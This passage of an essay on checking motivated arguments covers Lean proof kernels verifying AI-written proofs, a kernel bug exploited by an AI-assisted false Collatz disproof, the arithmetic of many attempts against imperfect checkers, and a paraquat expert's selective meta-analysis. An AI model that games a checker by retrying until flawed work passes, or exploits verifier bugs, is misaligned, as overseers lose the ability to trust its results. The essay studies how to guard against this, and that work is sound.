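Pappus's account is unclear on this point. In one sentence the geometer assumes the thing sought and follows its consequences until reaching something already established. In the next, the geometer asks what it would result from. Historians have argued about which he meant. The direction makes no difference when every step is reversible, as steps in Greek geometry often were, and when a step is not reversible, the synthesis would expose the mistake.

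### Leaving the checking to a small program

Checking a short proof like this takes a minute. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). No mathematician can personally verify every result they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. People often work backward in it. They state a theorem as the goal and name a known result that would imply it, and Lean replaces the goal with the conditions that the result requires, which become the new goals. Once no goals remain, Lean has a complete record of the proof, down to the individual rules of logic.

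A small program called the *kernel* then checks this record. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. The kernel has no information about how anyone found the proof, so it runs the same check whether the author is a careful mathematician, a crank, or an AI system trained to get proofs accepted by any means. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the software that helps people build proofs as "untrusted by design", because someone who wanted to cheat could bypass it.

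An overseer therefore doesn't need to trust the author or read the proof. This matters because AI systems now write proofs too long for anyone to read. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic sent the result to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a proof of the same theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, Buzzard reports that the proof checks out. The code has more than 13.4 million lines, and on a machine with 96 cores, checking it takes almost 20 times as long as checking Lean's entire mathematics library.

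Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem itself from this, because he was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right. The formal proof follows a 1995 account of the argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard is more interested in the possibility that AI systems will soon check newer parts of number theory, where he is less confident in the published work and where papers sometimes assume results that are merely "known to the experts".

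Something like this has already happened in mathematics. Mathematicians use *groups* to describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem classifies them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the *sporadic* groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that put the whole proof into Lean in 24 days.

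The work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem and prove it another way.

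The classification was still correct, so these were flaws in arguments for a true conclusion. Referees and readers had missed them for decades. Perhaps people check less carefully when they already believe a theorem, as gRR would expect, but Axiom's account doesn't show whether that happened here. The kernel applies the same standard however many people believe the result.

### What the kernel can't settle

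The kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

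That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the two lines had excluded 0 but covered only values of n divisible by 4, a correct proof would exist. Fermat found the main part of it in the seventeenth century. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it proved the whole theorem.

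Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of all the sporadic groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. That makes sense for mistakes that would make the theorem false. For example, if a sporadic group were defined wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group that exists. But a definition of "simple group" that left out some awkward cases would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

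Sometimes the formal statement is right but covers less than readers might assume. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 open problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been formally checked.

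A formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between an AI system finding any Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating the written proof, step by step. Finding a Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct, because the system may have changed the argument until Lean accepted it. They found such a mismatch between the formal and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up.

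This mismatch matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this doesn't stop an expert from checking a particular statement.

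An overseer should also check which axioms a proof uses. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but users can add more, and someone could add the theorem they were supposed to prove. Lean also has a placeholder for missing pieces of a proof, called "sorry". Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so an overseer who checks the list can easily spot these tricks.

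The owner of a small website, Artificial Wasteland, checked 26 of the site's own Lean files after reading Buzzard's post. *The Footprint Moved*, the site's write-up, reports that six different kernels accepted all of them. But two files no longer worked under the newest release of Lean, and for eight theorems Lean now listed an axiom that the site hadn't mentioned. In 13 places the site's text claimed more than the files proved. This is a tiny sample from one site, but the proofs held up much better than their descriptions. The unexpected axiom was one of Lean's three standard axioms and appeared because Lean's own library had changed. That is a good reason to record the exact version used, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends.

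Finally, the kernel may have a bug. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because it failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

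Many Lean users run a second, independently written kernel as a precaution. A week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative kernel, had also accepted the false disproof. De Moura explains that nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped but had a separate bug, which its developers had already fixed in the current version. The false disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

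Lean now comes with several extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Relying on con-leche still means trusting the official kernel, which checked the proof, the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes, and the software that runs con-leche, which could have bugs. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

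Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But an AI system that tries many things and keeps whatever passes may eventually come across a bug, even without any intent to deceive.

### Many attempts at an imperfect checker

Suppose a checker wrongly passes a flawed argument with probability e. If someone submits k flawed arguments, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects all of them is (1 − e)ᵏ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

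1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

A checker with e = 1% sounds fairly good, but after 100 attempts the chance that a flawed argument has passed is about 63%.

| Chance of passing one flawed argument | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This changes what an overseer should infer from a proof that passed. In the earlier example, X is at even odds, and Bob the partisan has a 60% chance of finding a valid proof if X is true. Suppose that he submits flawed arguments whenever he has no valid proof, and that the referee passes every valid proof and 1% of flawed arguments. If Bob gets one attempt, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.604/0.01 ≈ 60, and the probability of X rises to about 98%. If he gets 100 attempts and shows the overseer only one that passed, the overseer still sees a single approved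 argument, but the ratio is 0.854/0.634 ≈ 1.35, and the probability of X rises to only 57%.

So motive matters again when the checker is imperfect, because someone who badly wants a result will keep trying until a proof passes. Readers don't see how many attempts failed, much as they didn't see the six signs that the hired arguer left out.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Submitting the same flawed proof to the same program 100 times gets the same answer every time, so only new attempts count. But someone who learns from each rejection can do better than the formula predicts. A second checker also adds less protection if its errors aren't independent of the first's. If two checkers each passed 1% of flawed arguments independently, both would pass only 0.01%, and 100 attempts would get a flawed argument past both about 1% of the time. But the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture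 exploited weaknesses in both kernels at once.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote just after that episode that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using such a checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system specializing in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from false proofs that someone had tried to pass off as real, so Paulson's claim may still have been true as he meant it. But nanoda's results suggest that a second kernel makes cheating harder, provided it is up to date.

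Human referees surely have a much higher e than a kernel, as the errors in the classification suggest, and most arguments can't be formalized in Lean. This is one reason some AI researchers hope to use debates between AI systems to check long arguments.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and that the company released results on 372. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, so further attempts are cheap. If each of the remaining 3,600 or so problems had produced one flawed but plausible paper, and screeners had passed 1% of those papers, about 36 false results would have appeared alongside the real ones.

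The known errors are fewer than that. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics research. None of the withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

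Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts. For the others, a reader can't tell how many failures came before the published version. The number of failures hardly matters where there is a complete Lean proof, but the reader still needs to know that the formal statement matches the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had confirmed this. In November Xena Project still found that nobody had checked it systematically for many of the papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect that they would fail the check.

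## The expert witness in the paraquat litigation

Unlike a proof, a statistical estimate can be correct at every step and still depend on which studies the author included. That problem decided the first round of American lawsuits over paraquat, a weedkiller that Syngenta makes and Chevron also made until 1986. More than 5,000 people sued, claiming that paraquat had given them Parkinson's disease, an incurable brain disorder.

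One federal judge in Illinois handled these cases before trial, and four of them were due to go to a jury first. To win, the plaintiffs had to show that paraquat can cause Parkinson's disease, which lawyers call *general causation*. Their only expert on this question was Martin Wells, chair of the statistics department at Cornell University and a professor of clinical epidemiology. Wells combined seven studies and reported a "near tripling" of Parkinson's disease among people exposed to paraquat at work.

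On 17 April 2024, after a four-day hearing, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel barred Wells from testifying. She explains in *Memorandum and Order* (2024) that nobody could seriously doubt Wells's qualifications, which include 250 scholarly articles, but she found Wells's method unclear, inconsistent, impossible to replicate and "at times transparently reverse-engineered".

### Odds ratios and pooling

The study that mattered most to Wells came from Taiwan. In 1997 Liou and colleagues reported on 120 patients with Parkinson's disease and 240 controls without it, all from the same hospital. Of the patients, 31 had used paraquat and 89 hadn't, so their odds of exposure were 31/89, or about 0.35. The controls' odds were 22/218, or about 0.10. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 3.5. Liou's team, who matched patients and controls by age and sex, reported 3.22.

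An odds ratio of 1 means no association. For an uncommon disease, an odds ratio of 3 means that exposed people get it about three times as often as unexposed people. This doesn't show that the exposure causes the disease. People who spray paraquat often handle other pesticides too, and patients may search their memories harder than healthy people do.

Researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, they call the result statistically insignificant.

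A *meta-analysis* pools several studies into a single figure and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A common method works like this:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each odds ratio.
2. Estimate its standard error as (ln U − ln L)/3.92, where L and U are the ends of the 95% interval.
3. Give each study a weight of 1/(standard error)².
4. Take the weighted average of the logarithms and convert it back to an odds ratio.

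Liou's study has a standard error of about 0.148 and a weight of about 45. Tanner and colleagues' 2011 study has the next largest weight, about 10, with a standard error of 0.309. The other five, by Hertzman, Kuopio, Firestone, Rugbjerg, Dhillon and their colleagues, had very few exposed participants. In Firestone's study, for example, two of the 404 patients reported using paraquat.

| Study | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Share of the weight |
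|---|---|---|---|
| Liou (Taiwan, 1997) | 3.22 | 2.41–4.31 | 73.7% |
| Tanner (United States, 2011) | 2.5 | 1.4–4.7 | 17.0% |
| Hertzman (Canada, 1994) | 1.43 | 0.33–7.04 | 2.7% |
| Kuopio (Finland, 1999) | 1.21 | 0.18–6.31 | 2.0% |
| Firestone (United States, 2010) | 0.9 | 0.14–5.43 | 1.9% |
| Rugbjerg (Canada, 2011) | 1.01 | 0.13–7.55 | 1.5% |
| Dhillon (United States, 2008) | 3.5 | 0.4–31.6 | 1.3% |

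Pooling all seven studies gives 2.84, the figure Wells reported after correcting an earlier 2.88, but nearly three quarters of the weight comes from one study.

Rosenstengel doubted that Wells had weighted the studies properly, but this objection seems mistaken. Wells gave Firestone less weight than Hertzman, even though Firestone's interval looks narrower, and those weights are exactly what the formula gives. The method uses logarithms, so a study's weight depends on the ratio between the two ends of its interval, which is about 39 for Firestone and 21 for Hertzman.

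The judge was also puzzled that Liou's study kept 74% of the weight when Wells switched to a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and usually spreads the weight more evenly. But the most common random-effects method leaves the weights unchanged when results vary no more than chance would predict, as these seven do. So the arithmetic is correct, and the case against Wells rests on how he selected the seven studies.

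### Choosing the seven

In the first report, from October 2022, Wells wrote that the seven were case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and that movement disorder specialists had examined the participants in person. Wells gave scattered reasons for leaving out other studies but no list of rules. Under questioning by the defence, Wells called the selection "holistic" and said that "there's no algorithm to replicate", but that other researchers would probably end up with the same studies.

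Wells set out his rules in a rebuttal report six months later. He now said that he had considered 36 studies, used five eligibility criteria to cut these to eight, and then used five quality criteria to remove one of the eight. The excluded study, by van der Mark and colleagues, compared 444 patients with 876 controls in the Netherlands and found no evidence of an association. When the defence questioned Wells again, he couldn't remember how he had arrived at the 36, and he admitted that he had come up with the quality criteria after reading the eight studies.

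One criterion was that a study had to concern "occupational" exposure. Wells first took this to mean exposure through work, but then had to concede that Liou's study didn't qualify, because it included exposure at home. In the rebuttal report, he redefined the term to cover any use of paraquat, or any contact that risked getting it on the skin. By the second round of questioning, he took it to mean "direct contact", wherever that happened. Liou's study qualified under both of the later definitions.

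Wells's treatment of participation rates is harder to defend. A low rate can bias a study, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Only 45% of the patients and 35% of the controls approached for van der Mark's study agreed, and Wells marked the study down for falling below a new threshold of 60%. When the defence had asked earlier whether there was a required rate, Wells replied, "I don't have a number".

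Liou's team didn't report how many people had refused to take part. Wells still rated the study as higher quality on this criterion, and assumed 100% participation because everyone who enrolled had completed it. By that standard, van der Mark's study would also have scored 100%.

Wells also changed his standard for diagnosis. In his first report, he criticized van der Mark's team for relying on medical records instead of examining patients in person, but Firestone's team had relied on records too. In his rebuttal report, he accepted records if the researchers had used acceptable diagnostic criteria. He kept Firestone's study and still excluded van der Mark's, saying that van der Mark's team hadn't listed their criteria.

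Wells gave a reason for each of these decisions, and some of the reasons are good. Participation in the Van der Mark study was low, as its authors admitted. The bias shows up only when one compares how Wells treated different studies, as with the college applicants in Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment.

Wells came close to saying as much about another part of the analysis. Epidemiologists often judge whether an association is causal by considering a list of factors that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. One is whether larger doses go with more disease. Wells cited a study by Brouwer and colleagues on this point, although it concerned people exposed to paraquat drifting through the air, a type of exposure he had excluded from the meta-analysis. The defence asked why he hadn't also cited van der Mark's results on dose. Wells replied that they were "null results",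 whereas Brouwer "had positive results".

### The same sums with other studies

We can measure how much the selection mattered by repeating the calculation with different studies. The illustration below uses the figures in the judge's order, but it wasn't part of the evidence in the case.

The most important study that Wells left out was a 2020 study by Shrestha and colleagues, which followed farmers and other pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina, along with their spouses, for about 20 years. It included 87 people with Parkinson's disease who had used paraquat, compared with 72 in Wells's seven studies combined. It found a hazard ratio, a measure similar to an odds ratio, of 1.09, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.41. Wells excluded it because it followed people forward in time and so wasn't a case-control study. Tanner's participants came from the same population, so the calculations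 below use either Shrestha or Tanner, but not both. For van der Mark, the calculations use the figure for people with low exposure, 1.27, which is the less favourable of that study's two figures to the defence.

The last column gives the share of exposed patients whose disease paraquat would have caused if the whole association were causal. If an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, about half of the exposed people who get it would have got it anyway. A plaintiff has to show that paraquat "more likely than not" caused the illness, so many American courts look closely at whether a risk ratio is above 2.

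| Studies pooled | Pooled ratio | 95% interval | Share due to paraquat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's seven | 2.84 | 2.2–3.7 | 65% |
| Wells's seven plus van der Mark | 2.54 | 2.0–3.2 | 61% |
| Wells's seven without Liou | 2.01 | 1.2–3.3 | 50% |
| Wells's seven without Tanner, plus van der Mark and Shrestha | 1.69 | 1.4–2.0 | 41% |
| The same, also without Liou | 1.13 | 0.9–1.4 | 12% |

An analyst could get any of these results without falsifying a number. They could defend the top row if they wanted to show that paraquat more than doubles the risk, or the bottom row if they wanted to show that it barely changes the risk.

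The rows that include Shrestha's study are rough because they mix two kinds of study and two slightly different measures. Liou's and Shrestha's results also disagree by much more than chance would explain, which is a reason to distrust any average of them. For the fourth row, a random-effects model gives about 1.6 instead of 1.69, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.8.

The choice of which number to take from a study also matters. Wells's first report quoted advice to prefer figures adjusted for other possible causes. Liou's team gave two such figures, 6.44 for people who had used paraquat for at least 20 years and 0.96 for those who had used it for 1 to 19 years, both with wide confidence intervals. Wells used a less adjusted figure, 3.22. Replacing it with the two adjusted figures would have lowered his pooled result to roughly 2.3. Rosenstengel thought Wells might have had a good reason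 for his choice, but Wells never gave one.

The published interval around the 3.22, 2.41 to 4.31, also seems too narrow. By the usual formula, the numbers of exposed patients and controls in Liou's study give an interval of about 1.9 to 6.3, and matching by age and sex wouldn't normally explain the difference. With the wider interval, the study's weight falls from 74% to about 40%, and the pooled result falls to about 2.4. The judge didn't raise this discrepancy.

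None of this shows that paraquat is safe. In four of the five rows, the whole interval is at or above 1.2, and even Shrestha's team found a ratio of 3.2 among people with a previous head injury. But the plaintiffs needed the size of the effect, and that depends heavily on which studies are chosen.

### Writing the rules first

The standard remedy is *prespecification*, which means writing down the method and the rules of inclusion before seeing what result they give. For a meta-analysis like Wells's, a researcher would do roughly this:

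1. State the question and define its terms, including what counts as occupational exposure.
2. Describe how to search for studies, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search.
3. Set the rules for including a study, for judging its quality, and for choosing between several figures in the same study.
4. Apply the rules to every study found, and give the reason for each exclusion.
5. Report the result, whatever it is.

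Wells knew this, since he professed to follow the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide that calls for writing the method down in advance. In 2018, as a witness in litigation over testosterone treatments, he had agreed under oath that researchers should specify objective criteria in advance and shouldn't "cook the books". According to Schachtman Law's *Paraquat Shape-Shifting Expert Witness Quashed*, a strongly critical legal commentary, another court had already faulted Wells for reviewing data selectively and applying inclusion criteria inconsistently.

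Prespecification works because it stops the result from influencing the choices. Suppose an analyst faces five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to count exposure at home, which allow 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses. If a chemical were harmless and the 32 analyses were independent, at least one would show a statistically significant increase in risk about 56% of the time. Real analyses share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower. A referee faces the same problem when somebody keeps submitting flawed proofs until one gets through. An analyst doesn't have to run all 32 analyses to benefit from this freedom, because someone who has read the studies can often tell which way each decision will move the result.

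That also limits how much prespecification could help here. It works best for a new experiment, whose results nobody can know in advance. By 2022 Liou's result had been in print for 25 years and van der Mark's for eight. An expert who knew both could have written a protocol that included one and excluded the other, then followed it exactly. The protocol would at least have committed Wells to a definition of "occupational" and a rule for participation rates, which a critic could have challenged directly.

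Another safeguard is to let somebody else choose the studies. In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the research on paraquat using methods it had specified in advance, and called the evidence for a link with Parkinson's disease "limited, but insufficient". Wells's first report included two extra meta-analyses based on the agency's list, which the judge mentions only in a footnote. Pooling all the occupational case-control studies the agency had considered gave 1.81, and pooling only those it had rated as moderate or high quality gave 2.19. Both results were statistically significant. They seem more informative than the 2.84, since Wells had much less control over which studies they included, and they suggest a real but smaller association.

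A researcher can also report every reasonable version of the analysis, as the table above begins to do. Readers can then see how much the answer depends on the researcher's choices, which gives them much of what prespecification would have given them.

### Must the conclusion come last?

American judges decide whether an expert is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to act as gatekeepers for scientific testimony. It suggested that they consider whether the theory is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether other scientists accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

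The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *Claar v. Burlington Northern* (1994), in which railway workers blamed chemicals for their illnesses. Two of their experts had formed opinions before reading the relevant research. The court held that settling on a firm conclusion and "then doing research to support it" is the antithesis of scientific method, according to *Expert’s Results-Driven Methodology Leads to Exclusion and Summary Judgment in Paraquat MDL* (2024), a post on the law firm Faegre Drinker's blog. The post presents Wells as a good example of this fault.

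Taken literally, this rule would exclude a lot of good science. Researchers who test a drug usually expect it to work, and some are certain that it will. If they fix the number of patients, the outcome measure and the analysis in advance, their certainty can't do much to improve the result, and the drug can still fail. The rule would also allow some bad science, since an expert with no opinion about paraquat could read eight studies, form an impression, and then write quality criteria that happen to fit it.

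The word "firm" helps, as it did in Haack's definition of sham reasoning, because it excludes a hypothesis that the researcher is willing to drop. But while *Claar* seems to describe the right worry, its test isn't very practical, because a judge can't observe how firmly an expert held a conclusion two years earlier. It is easier to see that the expert changed a definition after it looked likely to exclude the most important study, or applied different tests to two studies. It would be better to ask whether the method could have produced the opposite answer, and whether the expert would have had to report it.

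Rosenstengel doesn't cite *Claar* and comes closer to this second test. She insists that she is judging Wells's method and takes no position on whether paraquat causes Parkinson's disease or on which studies are best. She doesn't object to limiting the analysis to case-control studies or to leaving out van der Mark. Most of her reasoning is about method, as she says. For example, assuming perfect participation in one study while counting the refusals in another would be just as wrong if the pooled result had been 1, meaning no association.

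One part of the ruling does concern the conclusion. The judge held against Wells the fact that no peer-reviewed analysis outside the litigation had concluded that paraquat causes the disease. She relied on a Supreme Court remark that method and conclusion aren't entirely distinct. This is partly reasonable, because if other people apply the same method to the same studies and none reaches the expert's answer, the expert may well have misapplied it. But the lack of outside support would be a bad reason to exclude an expert who had followed a strict protocol to an unpopular result, and the judge said that it wouldn't have been decisive on its own.

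The ruling also doesn't count as evidence that paraquat is harmless, any more than a "yes" from Klement's magic eight-ball is evidence for "no".

### The appeal and the settlement

Without Wells, the plaintiffs had nobody to testify on general causation, so the four cases ended. They appealed to the Seventh Circuit. Wood (2025), in *Paraquat Plaintiffs Urge 7th Circ. To Revive MDL Suits*, reports that at the hearing on 12 February 2025 they blamed "core misunderstandings" about what the law required of their expert.

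They defended Wells more fully in the lower court, where they argued that choosing studies is a matter of scientific judgement, which a judge shouldn't second-guess before trial. In their view, Rule 702 doesn't allow a judge to choose between Tanner's study and Shrestha's. They also said that the companies' own epidemiologist, Dominik Alexander, had worked much as Wells had.

The plaintiffs had a point about Tanner and Shrestha, and the judge agreed with them on the law. Her mistaken doubts about the weights also show why judges should be wary of doing an expert's statistics. But scientific judgement doesn't explain why Liou's study was given a perfect participation rate that nobody had reported. On Alexander, the judge replied that a flawed method doesn't become reliable because the other side uses it too. That is a fair reason to exclude Wells, but it means the ruling doesn't show whether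 the companies' expert would have survived the same scrutiny.

The Seventh Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled. On 14 April 2025 the two sides signed an agreement meant to resolve most of the litigation, and Kastanek, Gillett and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Motion to Hold Appeal in Abeyance*, asked the court to put the appeal on hold. It was still on hold that August, according to Kelly, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025), *Joint Case Management Statement*, filed in the parallel California litigation. The California court had also excluded Wells in November 2024 and had then refused to let the plaintiffs in its first two test cases replace him.

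The settlement hasn't ended the dispute. Gillam reports in *Judge Pressures Parkinson’s Victims To Accept Syngenta Paraquat Deal* (2026) that 183 of one law firm's 217 paraquat clients had turned it down. By late September, hundreds of people had refused the deal, although Syngenta had set aside hundreds of millions of dollars (Chandrasekhar, *Syngenta’s efforts to settle US herbicide litigation rejected by hundreds of plaintiffs*, 2026).

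Those who go on will need their own experts. Rosenstengel's *Case Management Order No. 25* (2026), issued in June, requires each expert who reports on a plaintiff's illness to identify every potential alternative cause of the disease, explain how they ruled each one out, and hand over all the records they relied on. Template reports aren't allowed. This is a kind of prespecification by the court. It makes it harder for experts to leave out evidence that doesn't help their side, though it doesn't tell them how to weigh the evidence.

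### Does the hiring side change the answer?

Wells may have sincerely believed in all of his choices. A single case can't show how much being hired by one side affects an expert, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign experts to sides at random.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on sex offenders. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts met a lawyer from their supposed side, then scored each offender on two standard risk assessment instruments.

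Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that case rated the offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. Other differences were much smaller. Differences were generally larger on a psychopathy checklist, on which experts judge traits such as lack of remorse, than on an instrument based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

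Scoring offenders differs from choosing epidemiological studies, and the experts had only brief contact with the lawyers. In real cases the relationship lasts longer and the fees are larger, so the bias could be worse, though real experts also know that the other side will question them. The difference between the instruments fits what happened with Wells. Which side hired the expert can affect a "holistic" judgment of a study's quality much more than it can affect the use of a fixed cut-off for participation.

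Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but an earlier study of real cases in Texas had a similar result. Murrie and colleagues found that experts for the state gave the same offenders higher psychopathy scores than experts for the defence did. That study couldn't rule out that each side had picked sympathetic experts.

In a different experiment, McAuliff and Arter (2016) had about 100 specialists in witness suggestibility review a police interview with a child in a simulated abuse case. The specialists' planned testimony favoured the side that had hired them when the interview was reasonably sound, but not when the police had asked blatantly leading questions.

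## Opposing advocates in court

Lawyers for Syngenta and Chevron exposed most of the faults that Rosenstengel found in Wells's method by questioning Wells at length. They were arguing from a fixed conclusion too. They wanted Wells excluded, and they would have looked for faults in any expert the plaintiffs called. Rosenstengel could still use what they found because she could check it against Wells's reports and answers.

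American and English courts rely on this kind of partisan scrutiny. In an *adversarial* system, each side's lawyers gather and present the evidence for that side, while the judge or jury mostly listens. In an *inquisitorial* system, which people associate with continental Europe, the judge does more of the fact-finding. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025), in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, think this contrast is exaggerated for civil cases and that continental judges don't gather all the facts and evidence themselves. But the two models are useful for asking whether two biased arguers can inform a court better than one neutral investigator.

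### When two opponents are enough

Milgrom's sceptical buyer could get the whole truth from a single salesman, but needed to know what the salesman might be hiding and what he wanted. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when competition between interested parties makes such scepticism and knowledge unnecessary.

Suppose a judge takes all evidence at face value and is about to make a decision they would not make if they knew all the facts. If the parties' interests are opposed, one of them would do better under the fully informed decision. That party can prove the missing facts, so it does, and the judge changes the decision.

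In the ten-sign example, four signs point to box B and six to box A. B's arguer shows the four, and a judge who takes them at face value gives B a probability of 84%. A's arguer then shows the other six, and the probability falls to 31%, the same as the curious inquirer's. The judge doesn't need to know that there were ten signs or think about anyone's motives.

Relying on opposing advocates works only if the parties are opposed. A divorcing couple may fight over every asset but not mention income that neither of them declared to the tax office, so the judge won't hear about it.

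The parties also have to know the facts. If A's arguer has found only three of the six signs for A, the judge sees four signs against three and gives B 60%. In a laboratory experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), which procedure worked better depended on what the parties knew. Two parties disputed a sum of money, and the one who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew a discrediting fact. In the adversarial version the parties controlled all the evidence and a referee only decided, while in the inquisitorial version the referee ran the inquiry. When Mr. Wrong alone knew about the fact, the inquisitorial version exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial version did better when "Mr. Right" had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

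A judge might make up for an ignorant opponent by drawing the right inference from a party's silence. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that the adversarial procedure is strictly better than the inquisitorial one, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator can choose how to allocate the burden of proof. If one party is more likely to have the evidence, the arbitrator can count that party's silence against it. But Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the decisive fact stayed hidden, people didn't reason as Shin had supposed. Adversarial deciders were more inclined than inquisitorial ones to split the money equally, a natural choice for someone who has heard two stories and can't tell which is true.

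Another assumption is that parties can prove what they know and can't fake evidence. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) studies parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. A judge who believed everything they said would favour whoever exaggerated more. Competition may still help somewhat. In experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), two competing experts who were free to lie told the truth often enough to improve jurors' decisions, and the threat of verification improved those decisions further.

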